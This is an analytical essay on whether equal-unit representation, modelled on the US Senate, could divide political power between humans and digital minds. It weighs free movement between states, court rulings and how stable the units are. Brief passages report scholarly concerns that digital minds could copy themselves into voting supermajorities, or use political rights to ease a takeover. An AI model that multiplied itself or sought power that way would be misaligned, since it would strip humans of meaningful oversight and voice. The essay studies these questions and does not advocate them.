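# Equal representation for places people can move between and for fixed kinds of being

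## What is equal representation by unit, and why apply it to humans and digital minds?

Equal-unit representation gives each group of people, or unit, the same number of seats or votes, whatever its population. A unit can be a state in a federation, an estate in an old parliament or a religious community in a divided country. The best-known current example is the United States Senate, to which each state elects two senators.

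A newer question is whether the same rule could divide power between humans and digital minds, which are minds that run on computers. If digital minds ever had a claim to take part in politics, they might outnumber humans many times over, and a guaranteed block of seats would be one way for humans to keep a real say. The Senate is the obvious precedent, but it may be defensible partly because Americans can move between states and the states themselves hardly ever change, neither of which is true of humans and digital minds.

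### What the Senate rule does to a vote

The Constitution gives each state two senators regardless of population. *Senate Democracy* (2018), an article in favour of reforming the Senate, attributes the chamber's unbalanced representation to this rule. The effect on individuals can be measured by vote weight, which is a unit's share of the seats divided by the number of its members. Wyoming and California each hold 2 of the 100 seats, so their vote weights differ only because of population. The Census Bureau's newest estimates, for 1 July 2025, are 39,355,309 people in California and 588,753 in Wyoming (Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training, 2026). California therefore has one senator for about every 19.7 million people and Wyoming one for about every 294,000, which gives a Wyoming resident 66.8 times the vote weight. These counts include children, so the ratio between actual voters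 would differ slightly. *Senate Democracy* puts the ratio at 67 to one and ranks the Senate as an outlier among the world's elected national legislatures.

Comparing the most and least populous states makes the rule look as lopsided as possible. Another measure, used in the same article, is the smallest share of the population that could elect a majority of senators. On the 2025 estimates, the 26 least populous states have 59.6 million residents, about 17 percent of the people in the fifty states, and elect 52 senators. Those 26 states are unlikely to vote together, since they include both Vermont and Wyoming. In the bitterly fought vote to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in October 2018, the 50 senators in favour represented 44 percent of Americans, a minority but far more than 17 percent. With fifty units, alliances that include both large and small states soften the effect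 of equal representation, which could not happen in a legislature with only two units.

### Digital minds and uploads

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including simulated brains as well as AI systems. An upload is a digital mind made by copying the structure and workings of a particular human brain, while a digital-born mind was never a biological human. This difference matters for comparisons with states because an upload might count as a person who has moved from one unit to the other, which a digital-born mind has not done. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that a human could survive as a brain emulation, much as people survive a coma. Whether anyone will manage to build such an emulation is an open question.

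In early 2025 Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that one will exist by 2050. Respondents thought simulated brains were the kind of computer system most likely to have experiences at all, but they expected machine-learning systems to have them first, which would make the first digital minds digital-born. Assuming the first digital mind arrives by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would take five years to collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans and ten years to match that of a trillion.

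The forecasts are of welfare capacity, meaning how much good or harm can happen to a being, not of headcount, so a few minds with enormous capacity could pass the threshold while casting hardly any votes. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. Answers varied widely too, with a mean of 89 years for a billion humans even without the respondents who said "never". The survey therefore can't show when digital minds would become a majority, but it does suggest that many people who have thought about the matter expect growth far faster than that of any human population so far.

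### The assumption of political standing

Having experiences does not by itself give a being a claim to vote, as the case of animals shows. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an AI system whose cognitive makeup resembles that of an ordinary adult. Emma lives under laws and economic rules like everyone else, but she cannot vote or own property, and her developer does not let her form political views in case they annoy customers. She seems to have much the same interest in political participation as a human, and Bradley and Saad present her exclusion as a moral problem under the heading of wrongful disenfranchisement.

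Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they base full political standing on two capacities, for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that a system could have both without feeling anything. On their view, a being could deserve enfranchisement and still fall outside Caviola and Saad's definition of a digital mind. They do not believe any current AI system has these capacities.

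Many people would not go as far as giving digital minds votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people some rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, but warns that other rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. A share of the seats in a legislature is a clear example of such power. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. The comparison with the Senate therefore assumes that some digital minds have political standing. Without that assumption, there is no second unit to represent, and humans can keep all the seats.

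### Why copying threatens one person, one vote

Given that assumption, the speed at which digital minds can reproduce makes it a problem to give everyone one vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software copies quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that firms can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. If each copy has the same standing as a human, and political equality means one vote each, digital minds would soon form an enormous supermajority. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

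Shulman and Bostrom consider defending a special privilege for humans but urge caution, given the record of similar past privileges. They put more weight on whether humans would accept the same restriction on themselves. If people could spawn exact duplicates, they argue, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". One possible change would require anyone who created duplicates to share a single vote with them. If that would be fair among humans, something like it may be fair for digital minds. They also raise the possibility of creating a digital supermajority whose members want to uphold the protections that humans enjoy. This would formally preserve one person, one vote, but the outcome would be settled when the voters were designed, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering consent is objectionable.

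In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman suggested that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer this very tentatively, among many propositions they are not ready to endorse "officially". Their concern is narrower than the one in the earlier paper, which was about the number of new voters, whatever they believed. A huge digital population whose members disagreed on most things would raise the earlier concern but not the one about minds made to support a particular cause.

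*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a humanlike being that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a full vote, the being can split before an election to get its favourite candidate elected. If the copies must share one vote, those that want to go on living separately end up underrepresented or under pressure to merge back, which for them might resemble a death sentence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that "one person, one vote" presupposes that persons are easy to count, but it may be unclear how many persons a system contains if it copies itself and merges again.

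### A fixed human share

Another way to modify one person, one vote is to reserve a set fraction of political power for humans, however many digital minds exist. Let H be the number of humans, D the number of digital minds with political standing, and s the fixed human share. Each human then has a vote weight of s/H, and each digital mind has a vote weight of (1 − s)/D. Dividing the first by the second gives the weight of a human vote relative to a digital one:

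(s / (1 − s)) × (D / H)

With 8 billion humans, 80 billion digital minds and an even split (s = 1/2), the first factor is 1 and the second is 10, so a human's vote weighs ten times as much as a digital mind's. Under one person, one vote, humans would hold 8 of every 88 votes, or about 9 percent, so giving them a one-tenth share would be close to proportional, with a ratio of 1.1. A ratio of ten is modest by American standards. With an even split, the number of digital minds would have to reach about 535 billion before the ratio matched the one between Wyoming and California.

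With exactly two units, equal representation by unit means an even split. If each side votes as a bloc and a law needs a majority, neither side can pass anything without support from the other, so each has a veto. If the human share fell to 49 percent, each human vote would still weigh 9.6 times a digital one, but a united digital side could win every vote. So between two blocs, whether a share is above or below half matters more than its exact size, and a high vote weight does little to protect a side that can always be outvoted.

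A fixed share would stop manufactured voters from outvoting humans, but the seats in the digital half would still go to whoever could run the most copies, unless another rule governed copying or counting there. The choice Bostrom and Shulman describe would then arise again among the digital minds.

A share of power is different from a share of wealth. Bostrom and Shulman think a case could be made for letting existing humanity control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, for example 10 percent. That is a proposal about property, and a legislature that humans did not control could presumably rewrite property law.

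No published work seems to develop the comparison between a senate and a polity of humans and digital minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar come closest, asking whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitutional order or relate as two distinct groups, and whether a member of one group could opt into the other's constitution. They leave both questions open. A two-chamber system appears briefly in dascient's *Martian Republics and Alien Treaties*, an exercise in writing prompts for AI systems, which sketches a Martian colony where a Human Council and an AI Senate must both approve any law affecting life support.

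### Place or kind, open or closed

The question about opting in bears directly on the Senate comparison, because it is easy to confuse two distinctions there. The first is what defines a unit. A state consists of whoever lives in a certain place, whereas a kind consists of whoever has a certain ancestry, religion, or biological or digital make-up. The second is whether a unit is open or closed. It is open if outsiders can choose to join it without unbearable hardship, and closed otherwise. Combining these distinctions gives four cases.

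| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Place** | A US state, where any citizen may settle and vote | A country in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote and foreigners need permission to settle |
| **Kind** | A religious community that accepts converts | Biological humanity, from the position of a digital-born mind |

American states are places, and people can move between them. Humans and digital minds are kinds of being, and the line between them looks closed in at least one direction. If equal weight seems acceptable for states but wrong for humans and digital minds, either difference could be the reason. To tell which, we can compare religious communities that take converts, which are open kinds, with countries that turn migrants away, which are closed places. Someone who thinks openness is what matters should be more comfortable with equal seats for those communities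 than with equal votes for those countries, and someone who thinks being a place is what matters should have the opposite preference. Uploads complicate this classification, because humans might be able to become digital minds while digital-born minds could not become human.

Two claims about states need testing before the defence of the Senate can be applied to humans and digital minds. The first is that people can move freely between states. Many Americans do move. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), 31 states gained more people from the rest of the country than they lost to it in the year to mid-2025, with South Carolina making a net gain of 66,622. Wyoming, where a vote for the Senate carries the most weight, gained only 1,732 people from migration over the same year, according to the Lovell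 Chronicle's *Wyoming population expanded at a measured pace in 2025*. These net figures leave out people who would move but cannot afford to.

The second claim is that states change little. If borders and the list of states stay the same for generations, nobody can easily create a new unit, or redraw an old one, to win the next vote. A line between humans and digital minds might be just as stable, but the population on one side could still multiply within a few years.

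## Does the freedom to move make unequal votes fair?

One answer to a Californian who objects to the Senate is that she could move to Wyoming. It sounds like a taunt, but there is a serious argument behind it, which rests on four premises:

1. Any American citizen may settle in any state.
2. People who settle in a state soon get the same vote as those who have always lived there.
3. Most people could bear the cost of moving.
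4. If everyone can get an advantage on the same terms and at a bearable cost, people who decline it have no complaint against people who have it.

If all four are true, the heavier vote attaches to an address rather than a person, and the inequality wrongs nobody. A law giving 67 votes to everyone with green eyes would be different, because people can't choose to have green eyes the way they can choose to move to Wyoming.

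American law settles whether people may move and vote on arrival. Migration data give some idea of how hard it is to move. Most of the disagreement is over who may complain, which is a moral question.

### The right to arrive as an equal

The legal premises are well supported. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), about a 1992 California law that limited new arrivals, for their first twelve months in the state, to the welfare payments they would have received where they lived before. One early challenger, a mother from Louisiana, would have received $190 a month instead of the full California grant of $641 for her family.

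The U.S. Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional. It divided the right to travel into three parts: a right to enter and leave a state, a right to decent treatment as a visitor, and a right for people who settle in a state to be treated the same as its other citizens. California had violated the third right. The Fourteenth Amendment makes Americans citizens of whichever state they reside in, and the Court read it as ruling out grades of citizenship based on length of residence. The Court added that states have no right "to select their citizens".

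*Saenz* concerned welfare, but an earlier decision, *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), concerned voting. According to the encyclopedia article *Right to Travel*, *Dunn* struck down a state law that required voters to have lived in the state for a year and in the county for three months. A Californian who moves to Wyoming can therefore expect to vote for its senators on the same terms as someone born there, after at most a short wait for registration.

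### Åland, a place that is partly closed

Some places admit newcomers without giving them a full vote. In Åland, an autonomous, Swedish-speaking group of islands in Finland, only people with the "right of domicile" can vote for the parliament or stand for it. According to *The special status of the Åland Islands*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, children acquire this right at birth if either parent has it. Immigrants can apply if they are Finnish citizens, have lived in Åland for five years and know enough Swedish. Anyone who lives elsewhere for more than five years loses it. The autonomy act, in the English version published by Finlex, allows exceptions to the residence and language conditions for special reasons. The required length of residence varies, according to Nordic Co-operation's *Population registration in Åland*.

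Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile* points out that the rule does not stop anyone from settling in Åland. National elections there follow the same rules as in the rest of Finland. But a family from Helsinki could spend years under regional laws made by a parliament it had no part in electing.

If Wyoming had such a rule, its heavier vote would belong mostly to the children of Wyomingites and to people who had served out a waiting period. The extra weight would be tied to particular people much more than it is now, even though Wyoming would still be a place. So the argument from movement works only for places that are open to newcomers.

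Åland's rule also shows why a community might want to be closed. If every Finnish citizen could vote there on arrival, Finnish speakers might eventually outvote the Swedish speakers whose language the autonomy protects. A unit that anyone can join cannot reliably protect the group living in it, so the more a defender of equal seats relies on free movement, the less she can claim that those seats protect a distinct people. Losing that claim may matter little for American states, which contain a mixture of interests anyway, but it would matter much more for a fixed human share, whose whole purpose is to protect humans.

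### Three versions of the argument

The premises above treat the heavier vote as an opportunity open to all, like a job or a university place. People often accept unequal positions if everyone has a fair chance at them, but those positions usually serve some purpose. A hospital needs surgeons, for example, and it would be pointless to let everyone take a turn at surgery. It is much less clear why a country needs some citizens to have heavier votes than others, and free movement doesn't explain why. A defender can make the more modest and more plausible claim that something else, such as the need to hold a federation together, explains why the seats are equal, and that free movement only shows that the resulting inequality does not discriminate against anyone.

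In another version of the argument, people choose the rules before they know where they will live. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people who are uncertain about their future position have reason to agree on rules that are acceptable from many positions. Free movement creates some of this uncertainty, since a person who might end up in any state has less reason to favour the one she lives in now.

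What would such a person choose? Suppose she has an equal chance of being any one of the N people in the fifty states. Her chance of living in a state with n residents is n/N, and her vote weight there would be 2/n. Multiplying the two gives 2/N, whatever the size of the state. Adding this up over fifty states gives an expected vote weight of

50 × (2/N) = 100/N

which is exactly what she would have if the hundred seats were shared out by population. On average, then, she loses nothing by agreeing to equal seats for states. But she gains nothing either, and she takes a gamble. On the Census Bureau's estimates for July 2025, about 70 percent of the people in the fifty states live in the 17 with above-average populations, so she would have a 70 percent chance of ending up with a lighter vote than equality would give her. She might accept the gamble if it bought her something else, for instance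 a union that the small states would otherwise refuse to join. In that case, though, it is the union that justifies the rule, and uncertainty about where she will live only makes her an impartial judge of the bargain.

The last version treats leaving as a check on government. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout described people choosing among many communities with different taxes and services. By moving to the community that suits them best, they reveal what they want from government. His model assumes that people are fully mobile, know what each community offers and are not tied to a job, as if they all lived on dividends. Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), compared leaving an organisation with staying and complaining. Departures can alert managers that something is wrong, but if the most demanding members leave first, the organisation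 loses its best critics.

The possibility that residents will leave can pressure a state government to govern well, because it loses taxpayers when it governs badly. It puts little pressure on the Senate, because federal law applies in every state. A Californian who dislikes a law passed with the votes of small-state senators would still live under it if she moved to Wyoming. Moving would instead give her more say over future federal laws, because her vote for senators would carry more weight there.

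A defender might answer that states can compete for residents only if they have real control over their own laws, and that equal seats stop the large states from overriding the small ones through Congress. This is a reasonable case for strong states, but courts could also protect state laws by enforcing constitutional limits on federal power, without giving anyone more voting power.

### How many people move

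In 2024, 7.16 million Americans moved to another state, or 2.1 percent of people aged one or older, according to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?*, which draws on the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The year before, over 7.5 million did, or 2.3 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *States with High Numbers of In-Movers From Other States Didn’t Necessarily Have* (2025).

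These moves accumulate over a lifetime. In its 2015 post *Homegrowns and Rolling Stones*, the Census Bureau reported that about 59 percent of people in the United States lived in the state where they were born. The share varies widely by state. The Arizona Daily Star reported that in 2024 it was 57.1 percent in Texas and 39.1 percent in Arizona. Some of the remainder were born abroad rather than in another state, including close to one in seven Arizonans. Still, a very large number of Americans have moved between states at least once, which supports the premise that moving is bearable for many people.

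It is harder to draw conclusions about people who stay, because some like where they live and others cannot afford to leave. Average migration rates also hide differences between groups. Raven Molloy, Christopher Smith and Abigail Wozniak found in *Internal Migration in the United States* (2011) that people with more education had higher rates of interstate migration. In New Hampshire, tax filers aged 26 to 44 accounted for more than half of the net gain from migration in 2022–2023, according to the New Hampshire Fiscal Policy Institute's *Younger Residents Lead Interstate Movement to NH* (2026). If graduates and younger adults can more easily move to places where votes count for more, the heavier vote is not equally available to everyone.

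The evidence on income is more indirect. California did not dispute the evidence in *Saenz* that welfare levels have little, if any, effect on where poor people choose to live. The judge who reviewed that evidence also noted that California's benefits ranked sixth in the country in dollars but only 18th after accounting for housing costs. This suggests that few people will move for a heavier vote, which is worth much less to a family than an extra few hundred dollars a month. It doesn't show whether poor families are content to stay or unable to leave.

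Vote weight seems to have almost no effect on where people live. Senate votes carry some of the most weight in Wyoming, Alaska and North Dakota, and some of the least in Texas. Yet those three states keep the smallest shares of the people born in them, while Texas keeps the largest, at 81.9 percent in 2023, according to the Badger Institute's *Wisconsin stacks up among sticky states*. Texas also had the largest net gain from other states in 2024, about 72,700 people.

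People who stay where their votes are light may still mind, though a defender can take their staying as a sign that nobody much does. One vote almost never decides a Senate election, so it would be foolish to change jobs and leave friends for a heavier one. But the combined effect of millions of light votes can still decide which laws pass. People may therefore have a serious complaint about the rule even though none of them would move because of it.

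### The Free State Project

The closest thing to an experiment in moving for political influence is the Free State Project, a libertarian effort to get 20,000 people to settle in one state and change its politics. In 2003 its 5,000 members chose New Hampshire from ten finalists, which the project had selected for their small populations and libertarian tendencies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Targets New Hampshire* (2003). Wyoming came second. New Hampshire currently has about 2.4 times as many people as Wyoming, so even people moving to gain political influence did not choose the state where each of them would have had the most. Presumably jobs and other ordinary considerations also mattered to them.

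The project had only 8,000 signatures by 2008, according to The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016). It reached 20,000 in February 2016, when close to 2,000 people had already moved. Signers had pledged to move within five years of that milestone, NHPR reported. A decade later, project leaders put the number of movers at around 6,000, according to NHPR's *'The center of NH political thought'* (2026). That is 30 percent of the 20,000 target and about 0.4 percent of New Hampshire's population. By comparison, 26,876 tax filers moved to the state from elsewhere in the country in 2022–2023 for ordinary reasons.

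The count of movers is rough. In *I Am a Free Stater. Are You?*, the Free State Project acknowledges that both its numbering of movers and its statement of intent fell out of wide use after 2016, so some of the 6,000 movers may never have signed the pledge. Signing also takes little effort, and some signers may never have been serious. Even so, most of the people who cared enough about politics to promise to move for it apparently did not move.

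Those who did move have had some success. One of them won a seat in the state legislature before 2010, and in March 2026 the state's House majority leader spoke at the project's annual forum. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 seats, or about one for every 3,500 residents, so a few thousand committed people can influence its elections. They have much less influence on a United States Senate election, where the whole state votes.

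Such projects stay small because moving is hard, but it might not be hard for digital minds. If the law treated a digital mind as a resident of wherever its hardware stood, about 590,000 of them could settle in Wyoming as soon as someone built the data centre, outnumbering the people who live there. The defence of the Senate requires moving to be easy enough that nobody is trapped, but hard enough that nobody can quickly capture a small state. Moving happens to meet both conditions fairly well for human beings.

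### The cost of leaving and the claim to stay

David Hume made the classic objection to arguments of this kind in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), where he attacked the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. Hume argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

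Moving from Ohio to Wyoming is very different from jumping into the sea. The mover keeps her language, currency and citizenship, and millions of people make similar moves every year. This answers much of Hume's objection, but not all of it. A parent who shares custody of a child, or a man caring for his sick mother, may be unable to move for a heavier vote without unreasonable sacrifice.

The cost of moving is only part of the problem. Suppose Congress paid the full moving expenses of any Californian who wanted to settle in Wyoming and found her a job there. Many Californians would still think they were entitled to an equal vote where they already live.

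Kieran Oberman defends a similar idea in *Immigration, Global Poverty and the Right to Stay* (2011). He argues that poor people have a human right to stay in their home country, so rich countries that could help them there cannot fulfil their duties simply by letting them immigrate. People build their lives around particular places, so an offer that requires them to leave is a poor substitute for what they were owed at home. If citizens are owed an equal vote, offering them one on the condition that they move to Cheyenne is inadequate for the same reason.

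Defenders of the Senate can point out that the stakes are much lower here. Nobody forces Californians out, and those who stay keep an equal vote in state elections and a roughly equal one for the House of Representatives. They can add that every place has advantages and drawbacks, and that people who choose California's climate accept its rents. But unlike the climate, the weight of a vote is something citizens decide through their constitution, and they could make it equal without anyone having to move. Calling a weaker Senate vote one of the drawbacks of living in California assumes that the rule is acceptable, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

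### What if everyone moved?

The extra weight of a small state's vote also shrinks as people move there. The Senate always has 100 members, two per state, so each person who moves to Wyoming slightly reduces the vote weight of everyone already there. If only 1.5 percent of Californians moved to Wyoming, its population would double and the weight of each vote would halve.

So any one Californian can get Wyoming's vote weight by moving there, but Californians can't all do so. G. A. Cohen gives a similar case in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are locked in a room with a single key, which any of them may use, but only one can get out. Each is free to leave provided the others don't, so they are not free as a group. An opportunity that people can't all take is a weak answer to a complaint that millions of them share.

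A defender of unequal votes could welcome the dilution. As people move from large states to small ones, the inequality shrinks, and it would disappear if enough of them moved. On this view, people can correct the inequality themselves whenever they care enough to move.

The numbers make that hard to believe. The fifty states had 341.1 million residents in July 2025, an average of 6.82 million each. To make the states equal in population, 124.4 million people, or 36.5 percent of the total, would have to move from the 17 states above that average to the 33 below it. Wyoming would grow to nearly twelve times its present size. At the 2024 rate of interstate moves, this would take more than 17 years, even if every move went from a larger state to a smaller one and nobody moved back. Actual migration does not follow that pattern, as the growth of Texas shows.

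### Why the Supreme Court rejected unequal votes within states

If free movement justified unequal votes between states, it should justify them even more easily between counties, since moving within a state is usually cheaper than moving across the country. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered unequal votes between counties in Alabama, which had not redistributed its legislative seats for more than 60 years. Marshall County, with 48,018 people, had one seat in the state's lower house, while Lowndes County, with 15,417, had two. A resident of Marshall County could have made her vote for that house count about six times as much by moving to Lowndes County.

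Voters' freedom to move made no difference to the outcome. The Court held that states must apportion both houses of their legislatures by population, because the weight of a citizen's vote cannot depend on where he lives. It declared that "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres." It also held that diluting votes because of residence violates the Constitution just as much as discrimination based on race or economic status. The movement argument treats residence and race as very different, since a person can change only his residence. The Court instead emphasized that all voters in a state stand in the same relation to its legislature and must obey its laws, wherever they live.

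Alabama had also proposed a plan that resembled the United States Senate by giving each of its 67 counties one state senator. The U.S. Supreme Court found the comparison irrelevant. The Senate came from a compromise among formerly independent states, and the Constitutional Convention might have failed without it. Counties, however, had never been sovereign and existed only to carry out a state's business. In a companion case from Colorado, the Court rejected the same analogy, although a majority of the state's voters had approved the plan in a 1962 referendum.

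So the Court set the Senate apart because of how the union was formed, not because people can move freely between states. A defender might say that this leaves room for another justification, since the Court admitted that almost three-quarters of the present states had never been independent. The original bargain explains Virginia's two seats better than Wyoming's. But a defender who offers free movement as the other justification must explain why it justifies unequal votes for Wyoming but not for Lowndes County. One possible explanation is that a state can redraw or abolish its counties whenever it likes, while states themselves are hard to redraw or abolish. The defence would then depend on the stability of the units as well as on free movement.

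### What free movement does justify

Free movement justifies different laws much better than it justifies unequal votes. If one state has high taxes and generously funded schools and another has neither, people who dislike the arrangement where they live can move to the other state. Moving may still be hard, and no state should be allowed to violate basic rights on the ground that its victims can leave. Within those limits, the option of leaving is a good reason to let states differ, because a person who moves is no longer subject to the law she objects to.

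The freedom to move also makes the inequality in the Senate less bad. Because newcomers become equal citizens of Wyoming, its residents are not a hereditary class, and the rule does not mark anyone as inferior from birth. A Californian's daughter may move to Wyoming and have a vote that carries more weight than her parent's. This is a good reason to insist that any unit with extra vote weight be open to newcomers, but the extra weight itself needs a separate justification.

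If humans and digital minds had unequal votes, even this limited defence would not apply to anyone who could not change from one kind to the other. A digital-born mind might be free to run on hardware in any state or country, but moving would not make it human, and uploading would only turn humans into digital minds.

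## Do the units stay the same over time?

The defence of the Senate assumes that states change little, as well as that people can move freely between them. This could mean that state borders stay where they are, that the number of states stays the same, or that states keep roughly the same relative populations. If a party can redraw a border or add a state, it can create seats for itself. Relative populations can change without any such manipulation, but the change can turn a modest advantage for small states into a very large one.

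### Borders

State borders have barely moved since the nineteenth century. The Constitution bars Congress from forming a new state out of an existing one without the consent of that state's legislature, and Congress has rarely formed states this way. The first census counted people in what are now Kentucky, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont before any of them was a state, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *1790 Census*. Kentucky separated from Virginia in 1792 and Maine from Massachusetts in 1820.

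The last such case was West Virginia, which became a state in 1863, during the Civil War, after Virginia's western counties refused to leave the Union with the rest of the state. A rival legislature loyal to the Union gave Virginia's consent, so it is debatable whether Virginia really agreed.

Moving that one border had a large effect on votes. In 1790 the whole area had 747,610 people and two senators. It now has four senators. Because Virginia has 8.88 million people and West Virginia has 1.77 million, a West Virginian's vote for the Senate weighs five times as much as a Virginian's. If the border had not moved, their votes would be equal. Still, this is one wartime exception in two centuries, so the claim about borders is mostly true.

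### From 13 states to 50

The number of states has changed much more. It has grown from 13 in 1790 to 50 now, which has cut each state's share of the Senate from about 7.7 percent to 2 percent.

Some of the new states had very few people. North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming joined the union between November 1889 and July 1890. Together they had 1.19 million residents in the 1890 census, less than 2 percent of the country, and they received 12 of the 88 seats in the Senate. New York had 6 million residents and two seats. Congress had split Dakota Territory into two states, which gave it four senators instead of two.

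Congress can still admit a state by passing an ordinary law. It last did so in 1959, for Alaska and Hawaii, and the 67 years since then are the longest period without a new state. The obvious candidates now are the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The District has more people than Wyoming or Vermont, and Puerto Rico has about 3.2 million, according to the State of Hawaii's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years*. Admitting both would not necessarily change who controls the Senate. Drutman (2020) pointed out in *The Senate Has Always Favored Smaller States* that even with four more Democratic senators from these places, Republicans would have had a two-seat majority in 2019 while representing 48 percent of the population.

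So the number of states is stable mainly because Congress has chosen not to change it. A defender of the Senate can rely on that stability less than she might want, since Congress could change the number after the next election.

### Relative size

The population ratio between the largest and smallest states has changed greatly. The table uses census counts from the Census Bureau's historical table *Population* and the 2025 estimates published by the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training.

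| Year | States | Largest | Smallest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 13 | Virginia | Delaware | 12.7 |
| 1850 | 30 | New York | Florida | 35.4 |
| 1900 | 45 | New York | Nevada | 171.7 |
| 1950 | 48 | New York | Nevada | 92.6 |
| 1990 | 50 | California | Wyoming | 65.6 |
| 2025 | 50 | California | Wyoming | 66.8 |

*Senate Democracy* reports that the ratio of the largest state's population to the smallest's has grown from eleven to more than 67 since the founding, and adds that James Madison predicted growing inequality. The figure of eleven probably comes from using Virginia's modern borders, which give a ratio of 11.7. Whichever starting figure is used, comparing only the founding with today misses the higher peak in between. *The decline of representation in our representative democracy* notes that the ratio "used to be worse". At every census since 1960, it has been between 59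 and 75.

The peak is a little misleading because it depends on Nevada, which was nearly empty. Without Nevada, the ratio in 1900 would have been 79. The smallest share of the population that could elect a majority of senators depends on many more states. That share fell from 27 percent in 1790, with Maine and Kentucky counted in their parent states, to 18 percent in 1900. It is 17 percent today, so most of the change happened in the first century or so.

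The historian Stephen Mihm instead measures the share of Senate seats held by the smallest states that together make up a quarter of the population. That share was 51.78 percent in 1790 and is about 61 percent on the 2025 estimates. A later version of *Senate Democracy* projects that thirty senators will represent two-thirds of citizens by 2040. This would hardly be a change, since the 15 largest states already have 66.3 percent of the people in the fifty states.

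These ratios also depend on who counts as a member of a unit. Of the 747,610 people in Virginia in 1790, 292,627 were enslaved, according to Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*. Virginia had nearly thirteen times as many people as Delaware, but only about nine times as many free people. Similarly, any figure for the vote weight of digital minds would depend on which of them had political standing.

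### States that changed places

The states with the heaviest Senate votes have changed over time. Virginia was the largest state in 1790, fell to 17th by 1900 and is now 12th. Florida was the smallest state in 1850, with 87,445 people, and is now the third largest. A Floridian's vote weighed 35 times as much as a New Yorker's in 1850, and now weighs slightly less than a New Yorker's. California also had some of the heaviest votes when it joined the union in 1850, because only Florida and Delaware had fewer people.

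Nevada changed the most. Its population fell by a third between 1880 and 1900, to 42,335. *Was Nevada the least populous state until 1960?* (Butterworth, 2023) reports that it was the fastest-growing state for five decades from the 1960s. It now has 3.28 million people and ranks 31st. A Nevadan's vote weighed 172 times as much as a New Yorker's in 1900 and weighs about six times as much today.

This turnover helps the defence of the Senate, because a rule that favours whichever states are small at the time is less like a privilege for a particular group. But the turnover is slow and incomplete. Delaware had the fewest people in 1790 and still ranks 45th in population, and Wyoming has been near the bottom since it became a state. A Californian who objects that her vote counts for too little today also gains nothing from the extra weight Californians had in 1850.

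### What repeated doubling does to an equal split

Humans and digital minds might form just two units with a clear border between them, but their relative size could change far faster than that of any two states. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and one million digital minds, each group holds half the seats, and the digital population keeps doubling. The weight of a human vote relative to a digital one is then the number of digital minds divided by the number of humans.

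| Doublings | Digital minds | Weight of a human vote relative to a digital one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1/8,000 |
| 6 | 64 million | 1/125 |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 1.02 |
| 19 | 524 billion | 66 |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | 1,049 |

At first the rule would heavily favour digital minds, giving half of all power to a population the size of a city. After that population had doubled thirteen times, there would be about as many digital minds as humans. Six more doublings would produce roughly the inequality between Wyoming and California, and after another four a human's vote would weigh about 1,000 times as much as a digital mind's. An even split that seemed too generous to digital minds when people adopted it could therefore become grossly unfair to them, even if the constitution stayed the same.

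How long this takes depends on the doubling time. Nevada's population doubled about every 17 years between 1950 and 2025, and at that pace 23 doublings would take nearly four centuries. If digital minds doubled every year, they would need 23 years. Shulman and Bostrom expect such growth to continue only "until limited by other constraints", so whether digital minds could reach 23 doublings that quickly depends on when those constraints take effect.

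Hardware is the most obvious limit on the number of digital minds. A participant in Caviola and Saad's survey estimated that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, or 10^15 operations per second. A trillion such minds would need 10^27, and the participant thought that much effective computing power might well exist by the time the first digital mind does. Another possibility raised in the survey is that a trillion minds would require a new kind of technology or expansion into space.

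A lack of energy might stop the later doublings but not the early ones. If digital minds were as efficient as human brains, which use about 20 watts, 8.2 billion of them would need 164 gigawatts, or less than 1 percent of the energy humanity now uses. The 8.4 trillion minds at the bottom of the table would need about eight times humanity's current total. With less efficient hardware, the doublings would reach the limit sooner, while better hardware or new energy sources would delay it.

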